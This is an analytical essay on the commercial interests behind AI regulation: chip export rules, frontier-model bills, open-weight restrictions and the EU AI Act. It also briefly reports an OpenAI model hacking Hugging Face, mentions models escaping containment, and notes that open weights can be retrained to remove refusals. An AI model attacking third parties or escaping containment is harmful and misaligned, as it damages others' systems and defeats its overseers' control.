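The security argument for the exemption is that American officials can investigate and punish a company based in the United States much more easily than one in Malaysia. But the exemption depends on where a company has its headquarters, not on how well it checks its customers. A Singapore cloud with excellent checks therefore needs a licence that an American cloud with poor checks doesn't, unless the American one serves Chinese customers above the threshold. Letting any cloud qualify through audited checks would keep much of the security benefit and remove most of the American companies' advantage.

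The rule gives a cloud provider that owns an AI lab little new excuse to shut out American competitors. Outsiders can verify a customer's headquarters and ownership and the number of chips involved, so the provider couldn't plausibly use the rule to refuse an American lab. A vaguer duty to turn away dangerous customers would make such a refusal much easier to justify.

The licence duty can fall on whoever sells or transfers the chips, but the seller may not know who uses them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told senators that tracing them is hard because the people renting computing power are "not my customers". In the clearest response so far, Nvidia announced on November 30 that neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits.

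Nvidia has used contracts to shift part of the work of complying to its smaller foreign customers, who have few other places to buy. Huang acknowledged that not every customer or country would accept the software. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave, which competes with some of those customers. CoreWeave gains nothing if the software reports only where a chip is, but if it also shows how heavily a competitor is using its chips, Nvidia would see information the competitor would rather keep private.

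BIS is taking public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so most cloud providers have yet to state their formal positions. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres to be the most disputed points. Large cloud providers have the most linked sites, so they have the most reason to ask for a looser method of counting. If they also defend the exemption for American companies, their comments will closely match their commercial interests. A large American provider that asked BIS to extend the exemption to foreign providers with good customer checks would be arguing against its own advantage.

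## Who gains from rules on model developers

Rules on chips and clouds affect who can get computing power. Most other American frontier AI laws apply to the firms that use it to train models. These laws require developers to publish safety plans, report accidents and pay for outside audits, and the strictest proposals would require approval before a model is released. Officials have also considered restricting open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Audits, approval delays and the loss of free competitors affect a lab's profits differently, so a lab can consistently support one of these rules and oppose another.

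### Which developers the laws cover

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to any developer that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. If it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. New York's final RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

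The federal FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers in the July version. The lowest uses California's 10²⁶ figure. The middle tier adds developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The top tier raises those thresholds to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

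*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares that revision with two newer proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own frontier audit and reporting rules.

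| Law or bill | Who carries the duty | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Model reports, incident reports |
| | Those with revenue above $500 million | Also a safety framework and risk assessments |
| FRONTIER (July text) | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations | Model reports, incident reports |
| | Those above $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending | Also a safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
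| | Those above $5 billion revenue and $10 billion AI spending | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |
| MONITOR | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI (draft) | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators on site, federal safety standards, liability |

All five put the duty on developers, so clouds and application firms have none unless they also train large models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google could therefore face these rules as developers while also selling computing power to other developers covered by them.

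Revenue thresholds can exempt well-funded labs as well as small firms. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a blog post about the June draft that preceded FRONTIER, points out that Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab, could avoid the heavier duties because it had no revenue. The July text lowered the revenue test but kept it alongside the spending test, so a lab without revenue could spend $20 billion and stay in the lowest tier. Established labs would then have good reason to complain about an exempt rival. The exemption is easier to justify for small firms. In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, supporters argued that it lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with unnecessary red tape.

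### Audits, delay and liability

The thresholds in frontier bills make it unlikely that small labs would face paperwork only large labs can afford, a common objection to these bills. A developer in FRONTIER's middle tier has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, or about $333 million a year. The highest first-year estimate from Rinehart's figures, roughly $1.1 million, is about 0.3% of that annual spending. Even a cost ten times as high would probably not force such a lab to close.

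The established labs also gain little because their rivals' unit costs hardly change. Their one advantage is that many already test their models and publish safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around such published frameworks. A law that requires what a lab already does costs that lab almost nothing, so large labs are likely to support it readily. They are likely to be less keen on giving outsiders new powers to inspect their work or stop a release. Existing duties further reduce the added cost of new ones. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, whatever Congress does.

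Approval could be much more expensive because it delays releases. Suppose Lab A and Lab B take turns releasing the best model, one every 120 days, so each leads for 120 days at a time. If approval takes 30 days for both, every release comes 30 days later and each lab still leads for 120 days. If approval takes 15 days for Lab A and 45 for Lab B, Lab A leads for 150 days and Lab B for only 90. Unequal waiting times can therefore put one lab at a disadvantage even when the approval itself is free.

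The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of one proposed pre-release regime, warns that such a regime is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. A shortage of testers could also create a queue, and whoever sets its order would affect the market. One lab might wait less than another because it has more staff to answer questions, because officials know it better, or because its model is safer, but only the last is a good reason. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

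Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, argued in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of accountable verifiers could keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. But competition helps only if verifiers compete on accuracy, and a developer choosing its own verifier may prefer a lenient one. For this reason, FRONTIER would have the government license verifiers.

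The SAFE AI draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer that charges for access can add the cost of insurance to its price, but one that gives its weights away can't, and it also can't see who is using the model. The same liability rule could therefore cost an open-weight developer much more per user than a closed one. Closed labs might welcome that, but they also run far more AI agents for customers and would face many of the claims, so it is unclear in theory whether they would gain overall.

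The draft's most unusual provision would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities, or the inputs to its development, may grow. A limit on the growth rate would let the leading lab keep its lead, while a fixed ceiling would let followers catch up. A lab's view of the provision should therefore depend on which version the regulator chooses and whether the lab is ahead or behind. Chip makers and clouds should dislike both versions, because computing power is one of the main inputs.

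### What a free model does to the market

In the earlier example, two labs pay 40 to supply a unit and together sell 40 units at a price of 60. Suppose another developer publishes the weights of a model that customers like just as much. Any hosting firm can run it for 40 a unit, including the cloud's margin of 10, and competition among hosts pushes the price down to 40. Customers now buy 60 units, the labs earn nothing, and the cloud earns 600 instead of 400.

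Suppose instead that the free model is a little worse, so customers value each unit of it at 10 less. The labs can charge up to 50 before customers switch. They keep all their customers and sell 50 units between them, but the threat of the free model lowers their price by 10.

| Case | Price | Units sold | Each lab earns | The cloud earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open-weight model | 60 | 40 | 400 | 400 |
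| Free model, worth 10 less per unit | 50 | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Free model, equally good | 40 | 60 | 0 | 600 |

A ban on open weights reverses these changes, so the labs gain while the cloud, its chip supplier and the customers lose. Those customers include application firms, which would also have fewer suppliers to bargain with. But they might get more assurance about where a model came from and who tested it, which matters more to a hospital than to a games company.

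A cloud that owns a lab is on both sides. If it owned one of the two labs outright, banning the slightly worse free model would bring it 150 from the lab and cost it 100 in cloud sales. With a smaller stake the ban pays only if

150 × stake > 100

that is, if the stake is more than two-thirds. For the equally good model, the figures are 400 and 200, and the stake must be more than half. Google, which owns its lab, should therefore lean towards limits. Microsoft should lean against them, since it held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025.

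The example leaves out training. Labs buy a great many chips to train models, and a lab that earns nothing can't pay to train its next one. Nvidia has a strong interest in free models, but it presumably would not want them to bankrupt its largest customers.

### The open-weight letter

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia published a letter urging lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) describes the signatories as chip makers, server vendors, cloud operators, business software firms, security companies and venture funds. They include Microsoft, Meta and IBM. *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) also names Palantir, which sells software to governments and companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, and James notes that no signatory sold access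 to a closed frontier model.

This is close to what the example predicts. Nvidia sells more chips when models are free, and Meta had spent years publishing open-weight models. By the example's numbers, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was too small to outweigh its cloud business. Palantir buys models, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the chief executives of Palantir and Microsoft had publicly argued that open models would help customers control costs. Google's absence also fits, though not signing is weaker evidence than signing, and Google publishes some open-weight models itself.

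By July 25 OpenAI had signed too, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. This is an exception to the pattern, because OpenAI earns most of its money from closed models. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn had attributed OpenAI's initial absence to its commercial interest, but also reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted America to win in both open-source and proprietary AI. Elon Musk, whose xAI sells closed models, is another exception, since he said he fully supported the letter.

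Both misses are fairly small. The letter opposed "premature" restrictions but did not commit its signatories to publish anything, so signing required little of them. OpenAI had also released open-weight models in 2025. A better test of OpenAI's position would be whether it lobbied against a particular bill that restricted its free competitors.

Anthropic had a more specific reason not to sign. TechRadar reports that the White House had just accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, of large-scale theft from American companies, including Anthropic. The worry is partly about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. A free copy made this way takes customers from the lab that paid for the original research. The signatories accepted the concern but wanted to address it through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

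On safety, they argued that closed models can also fail, and in ways outsiders can't detect. Public weights let many researchers look for faults and build safeguards, while concentrating the most advanced abilities in a few closed models would make any single failure more serious. They could point to a recent attack in which an OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restricted cybersecurity work.

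Supporters of restrictions point out that a developer can't recall published weights. It can withdraw a closed model, block a dangerous user or add a safeguard the day after an accident, but anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep the old copy and retrain it to remove its refusals. After the Hugging Face attack, lawmakers proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI models. No developer can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a strict version of that law would effectively ban publishing weights.

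These arguments apply to different models. Public scrutiny is valuable when defenders can fix a fault faster than attackers can use it, and less valuable when a model can help a novice do something irreversible. A rule that restricted weights only above a tested level of danger would address most of the safety concerns and preserve most free competition, so closed labs would gain much less from it than from a general ban.

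### Labs that ask for rules

Large developers have called for regulation since at least 2023. OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS. Microsoft's May 2023 blueprint proposed licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Microsoft argued that licensing data centres would improve safety by giving people a second place to detect trouble and stop a dangerous system.

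Both licences also suited Microsoft. A data-centre licence is mostly a fixed cost, which burdens the largest clouds least. A model licence would have slowed newcomers when OpenAI was well ahead, and press reports in early 2023 put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's future profits at 75% until it recovered its investment. That share is above the two-thirds threshold in the example, while Microsoft's later 27% stake is well below it. Microsoft's move from supporting licences in 2023 to defending open models in 2026 is consistent with this change in its stake, but also with three years of experience with open-weight models, which were far less capable in 2023. The timing alone doesn't show which mattered more.

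In July 2025, the European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

Open-weight developers should be the most reluctant to sign, because the code's safety chapter expects developers of the riskiest models to keep watching for problems after release. Meta's refusal fits this prediction, but Mistral, a French company that built its reputation on open weights, signed the whole code. Perhaps Mistral valued good relations with its home regulator more than Meta did, or expected less of the safety chapter to apply to its smaller models. Refusing also did not exempt Meta from the Act's duties, which apply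 whether or not it signs.

In 2026 the labs' requests went further. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed Pacing the Frontier. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. By September, *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) described labs that wanted a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight, which they said they couldn't arrange alone.

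Economic theory suggests that labs would favor a slowdown that binds everyone. If the two labs in the example agreed to sell only 30 units, the price would rise to 70 and their joint profit would rise from 800 to 900, while the cloud's income would fall from 400 to 300. Competition law forbids such a private agreement, but a government rule could have the same effect. A slowdown in training differs from a cut in sales, but it could save each lab some of the money it spends to keep up with the others. Chip makers would lose the sales that this money would have paid for.

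The labs' request and Nvidia's opposition therefore both match the prediction, but they are weak evidence for it, because a lab that sincerely feared its own technology would ask for the same thing. If it slowed down alone, it would lose customers to a less careful lab, as Lab A did in the earlier example when only it ran safety checks. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) welcomed the biggest companies' calls for regulation and argued that the law should require independent monitors inside all AI companies.

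Hsiao reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested the alarm over AI-driven cyber risk doubles as a sales pitch. He has a point, since a lab that calls its model dangerously good at hacking is also advertising its ability. But a lab can advertise without inviting outside inspectors who could delay its products, and several of that summer's incidents were real. Playing down the alarm also protects Nvidia's sales.

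The most revealing evidence is a bill that Anthropic drafted, the leaked text of which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess developers but let the evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. States could not pass their own frontier AI laws, and the department could never set standards for what counts as safe.

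Anthropic asked for cheap, lightly policed audits, which would not raise any developer's costs much. If it had wanted to burden its rivals, it would have asked for expensive standards that it already met. The draft is evidence against the theory of raising rivals' costs and for the simpler prediction that a firm avoids rules that might stop its own sales. Anthropic had particular reason to fear such rules after the government directive took two of its models offline in June. Hashim quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the company was more afraid of enforcement against itself than of weak enforcement against everyone.

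Anthropic's draft contained safety provisions that FRONTIER lacked, on company security, models escaping containment and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. A court's approval would also protect developers from an administration that wanted to block a model for political reasons, which is a legitimate worry whoever raises it.

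A coalition of advocacy groups had already made the opposing case to the Senate. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) in September, they wrote that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow and that companies can't be trusted to set the rules for their own products. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Anthropic's draft would have provided mandatory audits but neither the government standards nor the freedom for states, so on this bill the developer's commercial interest and the advocates' safety case led to different proposals.

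## Who gains from rules on applications

In the spring of 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI were both calling for government licences for the most powerful AI models, but in Brussels, where the EU was drafting its AI Act, they had been asking for rules on applications. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, cites minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to regulate the risks of particular uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. OpenAI had made the same case in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Rules on applications cover uses such as hiring, medicine, credit and consumer chatbots. They apply to the firm that builds the tool and to the deployer, which is the employer, hospital or bank that uses it.

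### Who should want duties on uses

A model developer escapes the direct cost of a rule on uses but loses some sales. Suppose a developer earns 1,000 in gross profit, and 100 of it comes from firms that build hiring, medical and credit tools. A rule that cut those firms' purchases by 30% would cost the developer 30. A rule on the model itself that took 5% off all its profit would cost it 50. The developer should prefer the rule on uses when

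share of profit from regulated uses × fall in those sales < share of profit lost to the model rule

Here the developer's preference reverses once the regulated uses bring in more than a sixth of its profit. Clouds and chip makers sell to an even wider mix of customers, so most rules on a single use should matter little to them. Consumer chatbots are different because the developer often sells them directly and can't leave the duty to anyone else.

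Application firms should want duties on their suppliers. They should prefer duties with fixed costs, such as documenting training data, to per-query checks, because a developer would add most of the cost of those checks to its price. They should be warier when the supplier also competes with them. If a developer that sells its own legal assistant had to inspect everything its customers built, it would learn which rival products were selling and gain a reason to refuse to supply one of them.

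Rules on uses can also help some application firms and hurt others. An established maker of medical devices already employs people who deal with regulators, while a software start-up entering the same market has to hire them. If the start-up's costs rise by more than twice as much as the established firm's, the established firm can gain from the rules, as Lab A did in the earlier example.

### The case for regulating uses

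IBM calls its version of this approach "precision regulation". In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), IBM's chief privacy and trust officer told a Senate subcommittee that a wrench can assemble a desk or build an aeroplane, and that the rules depend on what it is used to make. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends restaurants needs lighter rules than a system that helps decide who gets a loan. Montgomery wanted Congress to list high-risk uses, require impact assessments for them and have deployers keep testing the riskiest systems.

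Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (2021) gives a similar example. A restaurant could use the same text-analysis service to scan customer reviews, which is harmless, or job applicants' CVs, which might lead to discrimination. Microsoft added that suppliers often can't see what customers do with their services. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, compared models to the programming language C, saying that governments ban malware without regulating the language people use to write it (quoted in Willison, 2023). In the United States, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Mistral, also argues for regulating the use of AI and not its development.

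Supporters of this approach also cite the expertise of existing regulators. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, describes the British policy of leaving AI to sector regulators because they understand the context best. A medicines regulator can judge a tool that looks for cancer in X-rays better than a general AI office could. But Brown warns that small firms selling directly to customers may lack the access or power to deal with every risk in the AI they buy.

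The argument is strong for harms that come from how a model is used, such as a CV scanner that rejects older applicants, but weaker when the fault lies in something only the developer can see. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) accepted that good design by the developer can't guarantee safety in every use. But he argued that if application firms are to carry the whole responsibility in areas such as hiring or medicine, developers should have to give them the model itself, so that they can test it without limit. He expected developers to resist because they prefer to keep their models private and charge for each use. He also conceded that his proposal wouldn't reduce non-commercial misuse and might make it slightly worse.

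IBM did accept some duties for developers. Montgomery said developers should disclose technical information about a model and its training data. IBM already published "factsheets" of this kind, so the duty would have added little to its costs.

### Who counts as the provider

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, classified AI systems by their intended purpose and put most duties on the "provider", the firm that places the system on the market. A model that can do many things has no single purpose, so a firm that turned one into a hiring tool would probably have been the provider. Lawmakers changed this several times over the next two and a half years.

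| Date | Text | General-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific duties |
| November 2021 | Council draft under Slovenia | Outside the Act unless part of a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | Council draft under France | Some high-risk duties if high-risk use is possible |
| December 2022 | Council position | Some duties, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament position | Separate duties for developers of foundation models |
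| December 2023 | Final deal | Duties for model developers, heavier where a model poses systemic risk |

Large American suppliers wanted the early allocation of responsibility made explicit. In 2021, Microsoft proposed adding a "deployer" role and assigning accountability to those closest to the people affected. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021) wanted the text to make users responsible for complying when they develop a general tool for a high-risk purpose. Belgium's officials, by contrast, worried that users could end up with all the responsibility if companies were allowed to settle it by contract, and asked whether this would be possible in comments published by the Council of the EU (2021).

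The draft that suited suppliers best appears in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021). According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), France replaced it six months later, citing "a fair sharing of responsibilities".

The French draft would have exempted developers whose instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had sufficient reason to expect misuse. In a white paper it sent to EU officials in September 2022, OpenAI objected that this last condition would punish developers who looked for misuse and reward those who didn't. It proposed to exempt any developer that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The objection is sound, since a developer that never looked would have had no reason to expect misuse. But the proposed exemption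 would also have covered OpenAI, which already did roughly these things.

The same white paper dealt with chatbots. A draft report in the Parliament would have classed systems that write convincingly human text as high-risk. OpenAI asked lawmakers to rely instead on the Act's separate duty to tell people when AI has produced something. This fits the prediction that a developer that can't pass a duty on to anyone else would ask for a lighter one.

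Perrigo (2023) made the white paper public in TIME, in *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* that OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed substantially since. PYMNTS credits the company with success, but so many others were asking for the same thing that its influence can't be isolated. In September 2022, BSA (2022), a trade group for business software companies, and nine other associations urged lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out of the Act entirely. They argued that including it would put almost impossible duties on low-risk tools and hurt open-source developers.

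Small firms responded the next month. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, written on behalf of a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, said that duties placed downstream would be expensive at best and impossible at worst. A firm that rents a model can't inspect its training data, write its full technical documentation or vouch for the developer's risk management. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, warned that the drafts could burden small firms that adapt models while easing the burden on some of the world's biggest companies.

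The alliance's case is strongest for work that is the same for every customer. If 200 firms build on one model and each has to spend €50,000 checking the same training data, they spend €10 million on work the developer could do once for €50,000. The saving disappears for checks that depend on how each firm uses the model, because the developer would have to repeat them 200 times while knowing less about each product than the firm that makes it.

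Some buyers of AI did not side with the small firms. Agence Europe reports that associations of car makers and retailers joined BSA in a paper asking the Parliament to stay close to the original proposal. Car makers and retailers mostly buy AI or build it into other products, so we would expect them to want their suppliers to do more. They may have feared that any rewrite would bring them new duties too, or that developers would raise prices.

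### The European developers

By November 2023 the main opponents of duties on models were European. France, Germany and Italy sent the other EU governments a short paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself", and they wanted codes of conduct for foundation models instead of binding rules. Each developer would have to publish a "model card" describing its model's capabilities, limits and safety test results. The EU would consider penalties only after repeated breaches.

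Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) attributes this position to lobbying by Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. According to DW's report on the talks, the governments said they wanted to protect European developers from tough restrictions. The two accounts are compatible, since a rule on models would have fallen on the few European firms trying to catch up with OpenAI, whereas a rule on uses would fall on anyone selling in Europe.

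DIGITALEUROPE (2023), an association of digital industries, and its national counterparts warned lawmakers in the same month not to regulate foundation models "out of existence". Citing the Commission's figures, they also said that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market. This cost is a good argument for a shorter list of high-risk uses but a poor one for lighter rules on models, because the small firm pays it for its own product and might pay more if its model supplier told it less.

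The DIGITAL SME Alliance took a middle position in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It welcomed lighter rules for start-ups that build models, but wanted outside assessment of the largest models, judged by computing power and numbers of end users and business customers. This position suited both the members that sell AI and those that buy it.

Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach prevailed in the December deal, despite pressure from the three governments. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had met repeatedly with lawmakers, and the campaigners counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with industry. The meetings are better evidence of access than of influence, since the developers ended up with duties they had opposed. But the duties were lighter than campaigners wanted, and Mensch called the final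 Act "perfectly manageable for us".

### What suppliers owe their customers

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, sets out the final division of duties. For a hiring tool built on someone else's model, it works roughly like this:

| Firm | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Document the model, give information to firms that build on it, and, for models with systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk |
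| Firm that sells the hiring tool | Manage risks, document the system, build in logging and human oversight, and show that it meets the requirements |
| Employer that uses the tool | Follow the instructions, supervise the system and keep its logs for at least six months |

The main thing small firms won is that developers must tell their customers about a model's abilities and limits. Teichmann notes that it is unclear how much a customer can retrain a model before becoming the provider of a new one, which matters to any start-up that fine-tunes.

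Article 25 sets out when duties move from one firm to another. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The restaurant in Microsoft's example would therefore become a provider if it used a general text tool to screen CVs. This rule is close to what Microsoft and the Chamber of Commerce asked for in 2021.

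The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one. Since July 2026 the text has specified that cooperation includes, where relevant, sharing technical documents and known failures and giving access for testing. A supplier is exempt from this duty if it clearly states that its system is not to be made high-risk. OpenAI offered in 2022 to assess and limit misuse in return for a broader exemption, but Article 25 attaches no such conditions to this narrower exemption. A supplier that sold its own hiring tool could therefore use the statement to discourage customers from building competing tools. Whether that would be profitable depends on the switching calculation.

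A separate paragraph requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, access and help the supplier will give. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that this duty may be hard to carry out. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models, so a firm that builds on Copilot may ask Microsoft for information that only OpenAI has. An AI agent may call a search engine whose owner doesn't know that a high-risk system is using it. Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may stop serving high-risk customers, which would be a particular loss in medicine. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or advised the series in which his paper appeared, but the warning is plausible regardless of their involvement.

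### How contracts move the burden

Once the law has assigned a duty, firms can bargain over who pays to meet it. Developers do this partly through usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they buy access. In 2022 OpenAI would not support the use of GPT-3 to decide who was eligible for a job, though it might allow the model to suggest text for a job advert. Such a policy reduces harm and gives the developer a defence, because a customer who causes harm has probably broken the terms.

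Firms can also use contracts to try to stay outside a law's scope. The law firm Stephenson Harwood advises companies outside the EU to have their customers agree not to use an AI system's outputs in the EU. The EU AI Act may then not apply to the developer, and a customer who ignores the clause breaches the contract.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another firm's losses. It moves money between the two firms, but the firm named in the law still has to do the work the law requires. Its value depends on how much the firm giving it can pay. If a start-up with €500,000 in assets indemnifies a developer, and a court orders the developer to pay €5 million, the developer will bear at least €4.5 million. Large customers can sometimes get indemnities from their suppliers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims. Small firms usually have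 to accept standard terms, so Belgium's worry applies mostly to them. The EU's AI Office may publish model contract terms, but suppliers don't have to use them.

### The 2026 delay

The duties on high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new start date as December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules.

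Groups that represent smaller firms openly asked for the delay. The European AI Forum (EAIF, 2025) said that the technical standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready in time and that firms might have only a couple of months to apply them. The small-business association SMEunited welcomed the Commission's proposal in EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). A firm that designs its quality system before the standards exist may have to pay for it twice. But the delay hurts firms that had already prepared, since they lose their head start over rivals that waited.

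The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, however, described the wider package of changes to EU digital law as largely the result of lobbying by big technology companies, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre. A delay also suits large developers, because they sell more to hiring and medical firms while those firms have no new duties. Their written agreements with high-risk customers presumably become less urgent. Since small and large firms both gain, support for the delay is weak evidence of whose lobbying mattered.

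The delay may solve less than its supporters hope. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on interviews with companies, found that they struggled less with the Act itself than with how it overlaps with other EU laws, such as those on medical devices, machinery and finance.

### State rules in the United States

American start-ups object most to following different rules in each state. The Fortune commentary on state laws makes this complaint. The underlying problem is fixed costs, since a small firm needs much the same legal advice as a large one to sell in ten states.

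Colorado's 2024 AI law shows how application firms can gain or lose from these rules. It puts duties on both developers and deployers of systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. After businesses objected, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised in June 2024 to focus the law on developers and ease the burden on small companies that deploy AI. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

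That promise would help a small employer that buys a hiring tool, but not the start-up that built it, because Colorado's definition of a developer includes firms that make such systems as well as those that train the underlying models. Such a start-up gains when lawmakers move duties up to its own supplier or exempt small firms, but loses when they move duties from its customers to "developers".

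## Telling commercial interest from sincere concern

Whether they work on chips, clouds, models or applications, most firms have asked for rules that suit their own businesses. A sincere firm might have asked for the same rules, just as a sincere lab might have called for a slowdown, so these requests don't show that the firms' talk of safety is a cover.

When a firm takes the side that profits it, that is only weak evidence that its motives are commercial, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a purely commercial firm takes the profitable side nine times out of ten, and a sincere firm does so six times out of ten because its view of the risk often happens to point the same way. An observer who starts out thinking the two equally likely, and sees a firm take the profitable side, should raise the chance that it is purely commercial from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If the firm takes the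 unprofitable side, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. In this example, a mismatch between interest and position moves the estimate three times as far as a match. Real firms are also seldom purely commercial or purely sincere, since an executive who runs a careful lab will find it easy to believe that careful labs should lead the field.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known account of this problem is *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle. It describes how he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976 to review proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators what their rules cost, but many of them already knew, and some industry representatives feared he would succeed in eliminating costly rules.

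Yandle's example was Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists lobbied for the laws because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they removed the legal competition. Regulators were content too, since the laws were easy to administer. He thought such alliances worked best when the public was worried about something and the "solution" also moved money from one group to another.

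The bootleggers' profits don't show that Sunday drinking is harmless, but bootleggers and Baptists would want the law written differently. Baptists would want the police to pursue illegal sellers on Sundays, and bootleggers would not. Similarly, a lab with purely commercial motives should want a general ban on open weights, while one worried only about catastrophe should be satisfied with a limit on dangerous models.

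Economists and lawyers took up the idea widely. Yandle notes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that they used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust and the North American trade agreement. That breadth is also a weakness, since nearly every law has some supporters with moral reasons and some with financial ones.

### A scoring procedure

Scoring firms against written predictions makes it harder to see a pattern that isn't there. It takes five steps:

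1. Write the prediction before looking up the position. Work it out from the firm's layers, margins and ownership stakes, and write "no clear prediction" if these point both ways.
2. Count silence. List every firm with a strong interest in the rule, and score those that took no position as misses.
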